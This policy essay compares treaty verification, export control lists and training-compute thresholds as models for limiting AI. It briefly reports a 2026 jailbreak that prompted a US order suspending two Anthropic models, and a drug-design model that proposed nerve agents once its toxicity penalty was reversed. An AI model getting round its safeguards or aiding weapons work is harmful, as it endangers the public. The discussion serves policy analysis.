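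A draft of the protocol, also in the United Nations archives, has separate headings for lists of agents and toxins, equipment, thresholds, declarations and investigations. The part on declarations alone fills about forty pages, compared with a few lines for the ban itself. States would have declared places such as biodefence sites and high-containment laboratories, and international staff would have visited some of them.

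By 2001 there were two texts of the protocol, a long draft full of disputed passages and a cleaner compromise. In July of that year the United States rejected the whole effort, including both texts, as CBW Events notes. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would expose defence and business secrets. The first objection is partly right, because a state could comply at every declared site and make weapons elsewhere. But most inspection systems have the same weakness and still make cheating harder, and the alternative was no inspections at all.

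In 2006, the review conference created an Implementation Support Unit to help run the treaty. It started with three staff and has since gained a fourth post. The unit organises meetings and collects the reports that states file each year on their laboratories and biodefence work, but it cannot inspect anyone. In 2025, 113 states filed reports and 74 of those kept them restricted, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* The public can therefore read reports from only 39 of the treaty's 189 members.

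### The talks in 2026 and the American AI plan

States reopened the question in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group's seven topics include compliance and verification, scientific developments and the convention's organisation. The group works by consensus, so any member can block its report. It failed to finish on schedule in December 2025. The same month, Russian procedural objections cut the annual meeting of member states to a single day, as described in CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

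CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives a daily account of the talks that August. On the first day, several delegations declined to confirm wording they had accepted in informal consultations. By the end of the week, states had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text either formally or informally. But each part is provisional until states accept the whole report, and the remaining text covered some of the oldest disputes.

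The hardest disagreement was about trade. Some states want to challenge refusals to export biological equipment and materials to them, while exporters insist on their right to refuse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also singles out these transfer controls as deeply contested. States also disagreed about the role of consensus in any new bodies, and the United States raised questions about making verification measures legally binding.

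If states adopt the report, it would create another working group, open to all members, to develop measures for compliance and verification, but it would not create inspectors. Delegates agreed in August on much of what that group would discuss, according to a United Nations transcript. The Dutch diplomat who led the consultations based the compromise on Article I: prohibited activities, agents and toxins "including quantities", and equipment and means of delivery. The new group would return to the questions the experts left open in their report more than thirty years ago.

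The working group's last session opened on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the group to reach consensus that week so that the 2027 review conference could receive its report. At the August session, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". After 2027, the next review conference is not due until 2032.

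In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead other countries in enforcing the BWC, and promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". According to Fluegel, Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel thought the sudden American interest was more valuable than the technical proposal.

Little followed in the next few months. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, written by someone who had taken part in BWC meetings for 29 years, found no fact sheet or working paper supporting the speech. American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva that December. Its flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" as the first topic. The senior official there, Thomas DiNanno, suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders.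 On verification itself, he called for "new thinking" and did not mention AI.

AI might still be useful for narrower jobs. Software could compare a country's reports with its scientific papers, patents and purchases, and flag a laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing. Georgetown Security Studies Review recommends a voluntary one-year trial along these lines, with human analysts reviewing each flag. But it warns that countries that publish a lot would get the most scrutiny, while the software would have little data on those that keep their reports restricted. Even when a flag raised questions about a laboratory, someone would still have to find out what its work was for, and the software could not supply a right of inspection that states have refused to grant.

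### Chemical weapons: banned by purpose, inspected by list

The CWC's negotiators dealt with the same problem by separating the ban from the inspections. Article II defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients for making them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". To be exempt, the chemicals must also be of types and quantities consistent with those purposes. A "toxic chemical" is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, which includes the chlorine that cities use to clean drinking water.

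An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules, so inspectors don't have to judge the purpose of every chemical. Plants that handle more than a set amount of a scheduled chemical must declare it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has a staff of about 500 in The Hague, checks the declarations and inspects some of the sites.

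| Group | Examples | Yearly amount above which a site must declare | Yearly amount above which inspectors may make routine visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 grams for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2: significant risk, but some commercial use | BZ, an incapacitating agent; thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | 1 kilogram of BZ; 100 kilograms of other listed toxic chemicals; 1 tonne of precursors | Ten times the declaration amount |
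| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes; 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

No state may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, even for permitted purposes. The figures for Schedule 2 cover making, processing or consuming a chemical, while those for Schedule 3 cover only making it. The rule in the last row of the table exists because a plant that makes pesticides may be able to switch to nerve agents. It gives inspectors access to some factories based on what they could make, regardless of what they make now.

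Inspectors can use tonnage as a proxy for purpose because nobody needs a tonne of sarin for medical research. The purpose test covers cases that the proxy misses. Chlorine, for example, is on no schedule, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone drops it on a town to poison people. In 2023, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had done this in Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

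The Novichok nerve agents show how both parts of the system work. Soviet chemists developed them in secret late in the Cold War. In March 2018, one of them poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The CWC's schedules did not include that agent at the time. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

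The Salisbury attack violated the Chemical Weapons Convention without any amendment, because poisoning people is not a permitted purpose. But the inspections had a gap. A plant that claimed a peaceful reason for making the agent used in the attack could have produced up to 30 tonnes a year without declaring it, 300,000 times the limit for a research laboratory making sarin. Six months before the attack, the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile, but it could not confirm the destruction of anything Russia had not declared.

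In November 2019, the member states added Novichoks to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect. They adopted two proposals, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and one from Russia, and the new entries took effect in June 2020. Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent that was similar to the newly listed ones but not on any schedule. Chemists can alter a molecule faster than states can update the schedules, but the treaty still bans the altered molecule as a weapon.

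The schedules have their own procedure for changes. Any state can send a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who evaluates it within 60 days. The Executive Council, a body of 41 states, must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If it recommends the change and no state objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. If a state objects, the full Conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change normally binds every member 180 days later. By contrast, a single negative vote can defeat an amendment to the treaty's main articles. The new entries for Novichoks took effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack, which is quick for a treaty but would span several generations of AI models.

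The CWC allows any member state to request a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, to cover cases that fall outside routine inspections. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority. No state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, partly because a search that found nothing would embarrass the state that requested it.

A purpose test also depends on which purposes the treaty permits. The CWC allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, mainly so that police can use tear gas. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most from the gas. CWC members did not decide until 2021, by majority vote and over Russian opposition, that spraying such drugs is not a legitimate form of law enforcement. An AI treaty that exempted "defensive"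 or "security" uses would invite similar arguments.

### A purpose test for AI models

A version of Article I for AI might prohibit states from developing, keeping or passing on AI models of a type, or with abilities, that have no peaceful justification, and from helping anyone else to do so. It would not need a list of banned models or a compute threshold, and it would cover systems that nobody has thought of yet. States might accept it more readily than inspections, since they would be giving up only models that few of them would admit to wanting.

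However, it would cover very few models. Suppose a defence ministry trains a small model only on data from old weapons programmes, to work out how to spread anthrax over a city. The clause would ban that model because it has no peaceful justification. Suppose a company trains a large model that can write software, tutor children and explain virology, but can also help with some steps in making a weapon. The clause would allow this model because the company can point to millions of peaceful users, even though it may be more dangerous than the ministry's model.

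Inspectors also could not infer an AI model's purpose from quantity. Legitimate laboratory work requires only a small amount of a toxin, so a large stock is suspicious. But legitimate users will keep wanting more capable models, because the same capabilities that might help a weapons designer also help hospitals and drug companies. Counting copies of a model would reveal little, since a popular product runs on thousands of machines at once.

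An inspector also cannot find the purpose by examining the model's weights. Tests may show what the model can do, but not what its owner intends to do with it. Trager and colleagues cite a drug-design system whose developers had set it to penalise toxic molecules. It began to propose nerve agents once the developers reversed that setting. They did this to warn others about misuse, which is a protective purpose, but a weapons programme could make the same change and get the same molecules.

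In practice, the purpose test would restrict what people do with models and would rarely ban a model itself. It could forbid officials from asking a model for help with a weapon, or forbid a company from adapting a model for a customer it knows is building a weapon. These prohibitions are useful, but the evidence of violations would be in emails, contracts and records of what people asked the model to do, which investigators would usually get only after someone had done something wrong.

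For biological weapons, much of this law already exists. Article III of the BWC forbids states to assist any state or international organisation "in any way" in acquiring such weapons, and Article IV requires them to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on their territory. The CWC forbids helping "anyone" with prohibited work. These rules apply whatever the tool, so a government that gives a weapons team a chatbot is in the same legal position as one that gives it a fermenter. On this view, a separate purpose test for AI would add little to these treaties.

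The existing ban covers deliberate help, which is a good reason not to write it again, but it doesn't settle what a developer must do before releasing a model. American law, for example, punishes those who "knowingly" assist a foreign state or organisation with a biological weapon. A company that publishes a model for general use is unlikely to meet that standard, even if someone later uses the model to work on a pathogen. A government could read its duty to "prevent" under Article IV as a reason to require safety tests before release, and a review conference could endorse that reading, as earlier ones did for artificially created agents. But the BWC has no inspectors to check whether the government has acted.

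A purpose test also does not cover harm that nobody intends. A developer that loses control of a model has no hostile purpose, and neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the Chemical Weapons Convention would apply unless such a weapon was involved.

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, is more pessimistic and calls proposals for a treaty against making biological weapons with AI "disconnected from reality". The BWC's record on verification gives that view some support. The CWC is a counterexample, since rival states agreed to intrusive inspections of a large industry with many peaceful products. They were able to agree because inspectors could check tonnages of chemicals.

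An AI treaty could copy that arrangement, using a purpose clause to define the ban and a measurable criterion to decide who must make declarations and accept inspections. But the CWC's strictest limits fall on chemicals such as sarin that have almost no commercial use, so they burden companies very little. The most capable general-purpose AI models tend to be both the most dangerous and the most useful, so an AI body would have to inspect most closely the products that companies and governments least want to expose or delay.

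## Control lists: naming items and setting technical limits

A control list names items and gives their technical parameters. Exporting or possessing a listed item requires permission or a declaration. The chemical schedules are a short example. The longest lists cover exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as lasers, machine tools and computers. Since 2022 the United States has applied export controls to AI chips, model weights and two models by name.

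### What an entry contains

The entry for fast computers on the American control list is 4A003, where the 4 stands for computers and the A for equipment. It names an item (digital computers), a parameter (a measure of calculating speed called adjusted peak performance) and a limit (70 "weighted teraflops" since 2023). A licence rule then sets out the destinations for which an exporter needs permission. The exporter works out the machine's speed, compares it with the limit and looks up the country. For most sales, the customer's plans for the machine don't affect whether a licence is needed.

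Many entries on national lists come from two groups of exporting states. The Wassenaar Arrangement, established in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia, Japan and most of Europe. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has 35 members and covers rockets, drones and their parts. China belongs to neither group. Both groups decide by consensus and have no founding treaty.

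Wassenaar replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee whose members could block each other's exports to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar's members have no such power, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress. Each member decides for itself whether to license a sale. Members tell each other about refusals within 60 days, but a member can still approve a sale that another has just refused.

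An agreed change has no effect until governments write it into their own law. The European Union does this by updating an annex to its dual-use regulation. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues a rule. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) put changes that Wassenaar members agreed in December 2011 into American law the following July. It also finished implementing some changes from 2007. Some of the changes agreed in December 2021 became American law fourteen months later, in a February 2023 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

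Consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement has become harder to reach since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because Russia is a member and can block new entries. In September 2024 the United States imposed export controls on quantum computers and some chip-making equipment without Wassenaar's agreement. It waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls.

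### Missiles and drones: 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

The MTCR's best-known entry is a capability threshold within a domain. Category I, the regime's strictest tier, covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and members agree to refuse nearly all such exports. Seven Western powers set this threshold in 1987 to cover missiles that could deliver a simple nuclear warhead over a militarily useful distance. A satellite launcher that meets it falls in Category I regardless of its owner's intentions, because the same rocket could carry a warhead.

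Range and payload are good parameters for a rocket, since an engineer can estimate both from its size, engine and fuel. Manufacturers still design missiles to stay just under the limits. Russia markets an export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. The entry closes one loophole by taking account of trade-offs between range and payload. In the 1990s China advertised its M-11 missile as carrying 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres, and American officials argued that it would fly more than 300 kilometres with a lighter warhead.

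The MTCR's limits have worked less well for drones. The American MQ-9 Reaper can carry about 1,700 kilograms and fly about 1,850 kilometres, so it fell in the same tier as a ballistic missile, although it is a slow aircraft that returns to base. The Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia has launched at Ukrainian cities in huge numbers, flies well over 1,000 kilometres but carries a warhead of only roughly 50 kilograms. That is far below the payload line, so it falls in the more lenient tier. The line was a proxy for the ability to deliver a nuclear weapon, and it is a poor guide to how much damage a drone does.

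The United States tried to persuade the other members to relax the entry for slow drones and failed. In July 2020 it announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they were in the lenient tier. American manufacturers had been losing sales to China, which could sell similar drones without the obligations of an MTCR member. In September 2025 the State Department went further, saying it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The MTCR's text has not changed, but its most important member now applies it differently. Other members could do the same for systems they want to sell.

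### Limits on computer performance

Computers are the closest precedent for AI, because governments spent the 1990s trying to control a general-purpose technology by a single measure. They rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Computers above a set limit needed a licence because fast computers can help design nuclear weapons and run command systems, among other military uses. McLoughlin and Fergusson trace how American officials kept raising the limit.

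| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

By 2004 a new desktop computer managed 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1992.

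In *Export Controls* (2000), Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), concluded that the system was ineffective. Officials set the August 2000 limit by asking industry which computers would be on the mass market within six months. The answer included an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS, so officials chose 28,000. The law also required the president to assess every significant military use of the computers he was releasing from control. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had found 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report covered only 22.

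GAO's experts called the metric "outdated and invalid". MTOPS depended mostly on a processor's clock speed and left out how fast it could fetch data from memory. Calculated and actual performance could differ by a factor of two. The worst problem was that anyone could link ordinary uncontrolled computers into a cluster of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. GAO printed a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India. Staff at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, pointed out, however, that such clusters were harder to run than to build.

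The officials' approach had some merit, since requiring licences for computers that are sold everywhere would burden exporters and stop nobody. McLoughlin and Fergusson report another defence, that an imperfect benchmark is better than none because it gives everyone a common way to classify computers. But the limit was supposed to reflect danger, not what was on sale. Computers below the limit had always been capable of much of the dangerous work. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. When the limit jumped to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the official justification again focused on availability.

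In December 2005 Wassenaar's members agreed to replace the metric, and the United States followed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new metric, adjusted peak performance, counts the additions and multiplications each processor can do per second on numbers at least 64 bits long. It multiplies that count by 0.9 for processors built to work on long rows of numbers at once and by 0.3 for the rest, then adds up the results for all the processors. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. Members had to raise this limit repeatedly too, and it is now more than ninety times higher.

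The new measure also became outdated in a way that raising the limit could not fix. Scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, but developers train AI models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip built for AI can be extremely fast at calculations with these shorter numbers but much slower with 64-bit ones, so the United States needed another formula to control AI chips.

### The chip formula, worked through

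In October 2022 BIS added new entries for AI chips, along with controls on particular end uses, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) describes. The measure in the chip entry, later named total processing performance (TPP), is simple:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but the score is the same (624 × 8 = 4,992). Multiplying by bit length stops a company from changing a chip's score by quoting its speed for a different number format. The limit was 4,800, so the A100 exceeded it by 4 percent.

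The 2022 entry covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The A100 ran at exactly 600. Within about a month, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing power but a link of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed, with the same 400-gigabyte link and a TPP more than three times the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

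BIS rewrote the entry in October 2023 and dropped the link speed criterion, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to bring a chip under control. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that companies couldn't avoid the limit by selling several small chips instead of a big one. A lower tier with lighter restrictions began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

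Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its area was 814 square millimetres, so its density was about 2.9. It fell 32 points of TPP short of the lower tier's first condition and 0.3 of density short of the second. But Nvidia gave it faster memory than the H100, its leading chip at the time, and memory speed matters a great deal for running a model after training. The government told Nvidia by letter in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence anyway, then relented that summer.

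| Nvidia chip | Calculation | TPP | Link, gigabytes per second | Treatment for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence from 2022 |
| A800 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 400 | Free until October 2023, then licence |
| H800 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 400 | Free until October 2023, then licence |
| RTX 4090 D, a gaming card | 294 × 16 | 4,704 | No dedicated link | Below the 4,800 limit |
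| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 900 | Below the list's limits; licence by letter from April 2025 |
| H200 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 900 | Licence; case-by-case review from January 2026 |

The last row reflects a change of policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume it would refuse licences for such chips. BIS promised in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) to judge exports of the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to China case by case. According to the Compute Law Blog, the new policy covers direct exports from the United States of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, but Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the TPP limit, at about 36,000. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions, including proof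 of sufficient supply in the United States and independent testing of the chips.

So within four years the government had set limits on link speed, density and memory bandwidth as well as TPP. Each time, Nvidia reduced the property that the rule limited and kept or improved one that it didn't. Still, the H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, so a Chinese laboratory that could buy only H20s was worse off than its American rivals.

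### Catch-all controls

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had built its weapons programmes partly with imported goods that no list covered. Governments responded with catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows of a prohibited end use or the government informs the exporter of one. European Union law, for example, requires permission to export any item once the authorities tell the exporter that it may be for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Like the purpose test in the weapons conventions, these controls depend on how an item will be used, but they place the duty on the exporter.

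A seller may not know much about the buyer. The American computer export rules of 1996 set a lower performance limit for military buyers than for civilian ones and left exporters to determine which kind of buyer they had. The following year, several computers went to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without a licence, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). McLoughlin and Fergusson describe 16 IBM machines that ended up at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. Congress then gave officials ten days to object to each planned sale of a fast computer to such countries, and required checks after delivery. By January 2002, about 700 of these checks had still not been done.

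A government with better intelligence than the seller can supply the missing knowledge. The United States does this through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a given export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains the statutory basis for these letters and notes their regular use for chip exports to China. Nvidia and AMD received such letters in August 2022, weeks before the first chip entries appeared. Another letter covered the H20. These letters are fast, and a company can't design around a limit it hasn't seen.

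Governments also name buyers. The American Entity List names organisations to which certain goods can be sent only under licence. In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Factories anywhere that use American technology need permission to send them advanced chips. A listed buyer can get around the restriction by setting up a new company under another name.

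### Model weights and two named models

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration added model weights to the list as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The new entry, which Faegre Drinker (2025) identifies as 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The E stands for technology, meaning know-how rather than equipment. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the licence requirement applied worldwide and extended to weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology.

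An inspector can read a chip's model number, but nobody can tell from a model's weights how many operations were used to train it. That figure exists only in the developer's records. The entry also excluded published weights, because export controls generally don't cover information that anyone can obtain. A developer could therefore remove a model from the control's scope by publishing it, which no government can reverse. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

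No company ever had to apply for a licence under the entry. Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but days earlier the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce them, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records. Industry and allied governments had protested. The entry stayed in the regulations until BIS formally deleted it in November 2026.

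Because the control list had no working entry for AI models, the Commerce Department acted by letter. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

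The order responded to a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. An order that names a model doesn't need a technical parameter or limit, but nothing obliges the government to treat the next equally capable model the same way.

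Using a model over the internet also may not be an export, since the weights never leave the company's servers and the user sees only an answer. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules and had said that potential access to technology isn't a release of it. Commerce might reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Rozenshtein offers a narrower theory, that some answers could count as controlled technology if they contain what someone needs to build a cyberweapon. That theory would more easily justify filtering certain answers than banning all foreign users.

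The letter also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners from every country. A catch-all control is supposed to depend on a particular end use, but the Harvard essay notes that the letter didn't explain which end use the models served.

About two weeks later, Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the 18-day shutdown on the lack of a standard process for evaluating models and choosing a proportionate remedy.

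The episode also affected OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a broad launch. An executive order of 2 June had said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of another letter makes the "voluntary" framework under that order compulsory in practice. The administration has kept the framework secret, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists which models it covers as one of the open questions.

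### Renting chips instead of buying them

American rules have also had to deal with customers who use chips without buying them. Since November 2023, selling an advanced chip has required a licence if the buyer is headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, even when the buyer operates elsewhere. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Chinese company could rent time on chips that a Malaysian data centre had bought for itself.

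The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 combines a catch-all control with a numerical limit. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies with headquarters in those countries. This limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s or 2,400 A100s. The rule adds together data centres that operate as a linked whole, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between buildings. Twenty-six years earlier, GAO had criticised the old computer limits for ignoring clusters.

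The rule also applies when a data centre changes customers after the sale, and operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule extends licensing for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It seems a company could still do this by renting 700 H200s from each of several unconnected data centres, since each would stay under the limit.

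### Control lists on the five tests

Control lists do best on observability. Anyone can calculate an A100's total processing performance (TPP) from the manufacturer's data sheet, and a customs officer can inspect the chip. This advantage is much smaller for model weights, and it disappears when the scope rule is set out in a confidential letter.

Technical limits have not lasted well. The limit for computers rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. A faster amendment procedure would help, but whoever revises a limit also needs evidence about the danger. American officials announced four increases between July 1999 and January 2001, which is about as fast as any treaty body could hope to move. The Defense and Commerce study had found 47 military applications that ran on machines between the old limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one of 28,000, but the government hadn't assessed what it would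 mean for Russia or China to run them.

A control list has good coverage if one or two numbers account for most of what makes an item dangerous. Range and payload come close to doing this for ballistic missiles. Chips have needed at least four parameters, and AI models probably will too, because their abilities in biology, hacking and persuasion don't necessarily rise together. Catch-all controls cover some of what a list misses, but they depend on what sellers and governments know about the customer.

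Publishing a limit also gives companies a reason to design products that fall just under it, as the Iskander and the H20 show. Keeping the limit secret prevents this, but would hardly work for an international institution. States won't accept duties under a limit they can't see, and a body that could send "is informed" letters would face constant suspicion about which countries' companies received them.

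States have accepted export lists fairly readily, mainly because Wassenaar and the MTCR leave each licensing decision to national governments, but also because the members are suppliers agreeing on what other countries may buy. A suppliers' arrangement wouldn't suit an AI institution that wanted China as a member, since China is the main target of the chip rules and had no part in writing them.

Export lists also apply only to transfers, and adding entries would not change that. A company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only in its own offices in its home country may export nothing. An AI institution could use similar list entries but attach a different duty to them, such as declaration or inspection, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. It would then need a parameter that inspectors could check before a model is released. The deleted entry for model weights used training compute,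 as do several AI safety laws.

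## Training compute as the trigger

Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and South Korea use training compute to decide which general-purpose models need extra oversight. Training compute is a practical trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, so a rule can apply before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. For years, it was also a fairly reliable guide to how capable a model would be.

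*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured the link between compute and capability. It combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to score the models' capability on a single scale. Among models built with the same methods and data, the score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. On average across three generations of Meta's Llama models, ten times the compute added about 0.39 points. That is close to the gap between the first GPT-4 (1.60) and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.97).

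### Estimating a model's training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes in training. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller costs, but it is usually accurate enough to show which side of a legal limit a model falls on.

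Two of the Llama 3.1 models that Meta released in July 2024 fall on opposite sides of 10<sup>25</sup>, the European figure:

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 15 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

N needs a careful definition because many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. The formula gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> if N is 37 billion, well under the European figure, and 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> if N is 671 billion, well over it. The lower result is correct, but a treaty that referred only to "parameters" would leave room for dispute over which number to use.

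Someone who knows the hardware can check an estimate of training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed the developer achieved. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3. That matches the estimate of 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations if the chips ran at a third of their rated 16-bit speed, which is normal for a large training run.

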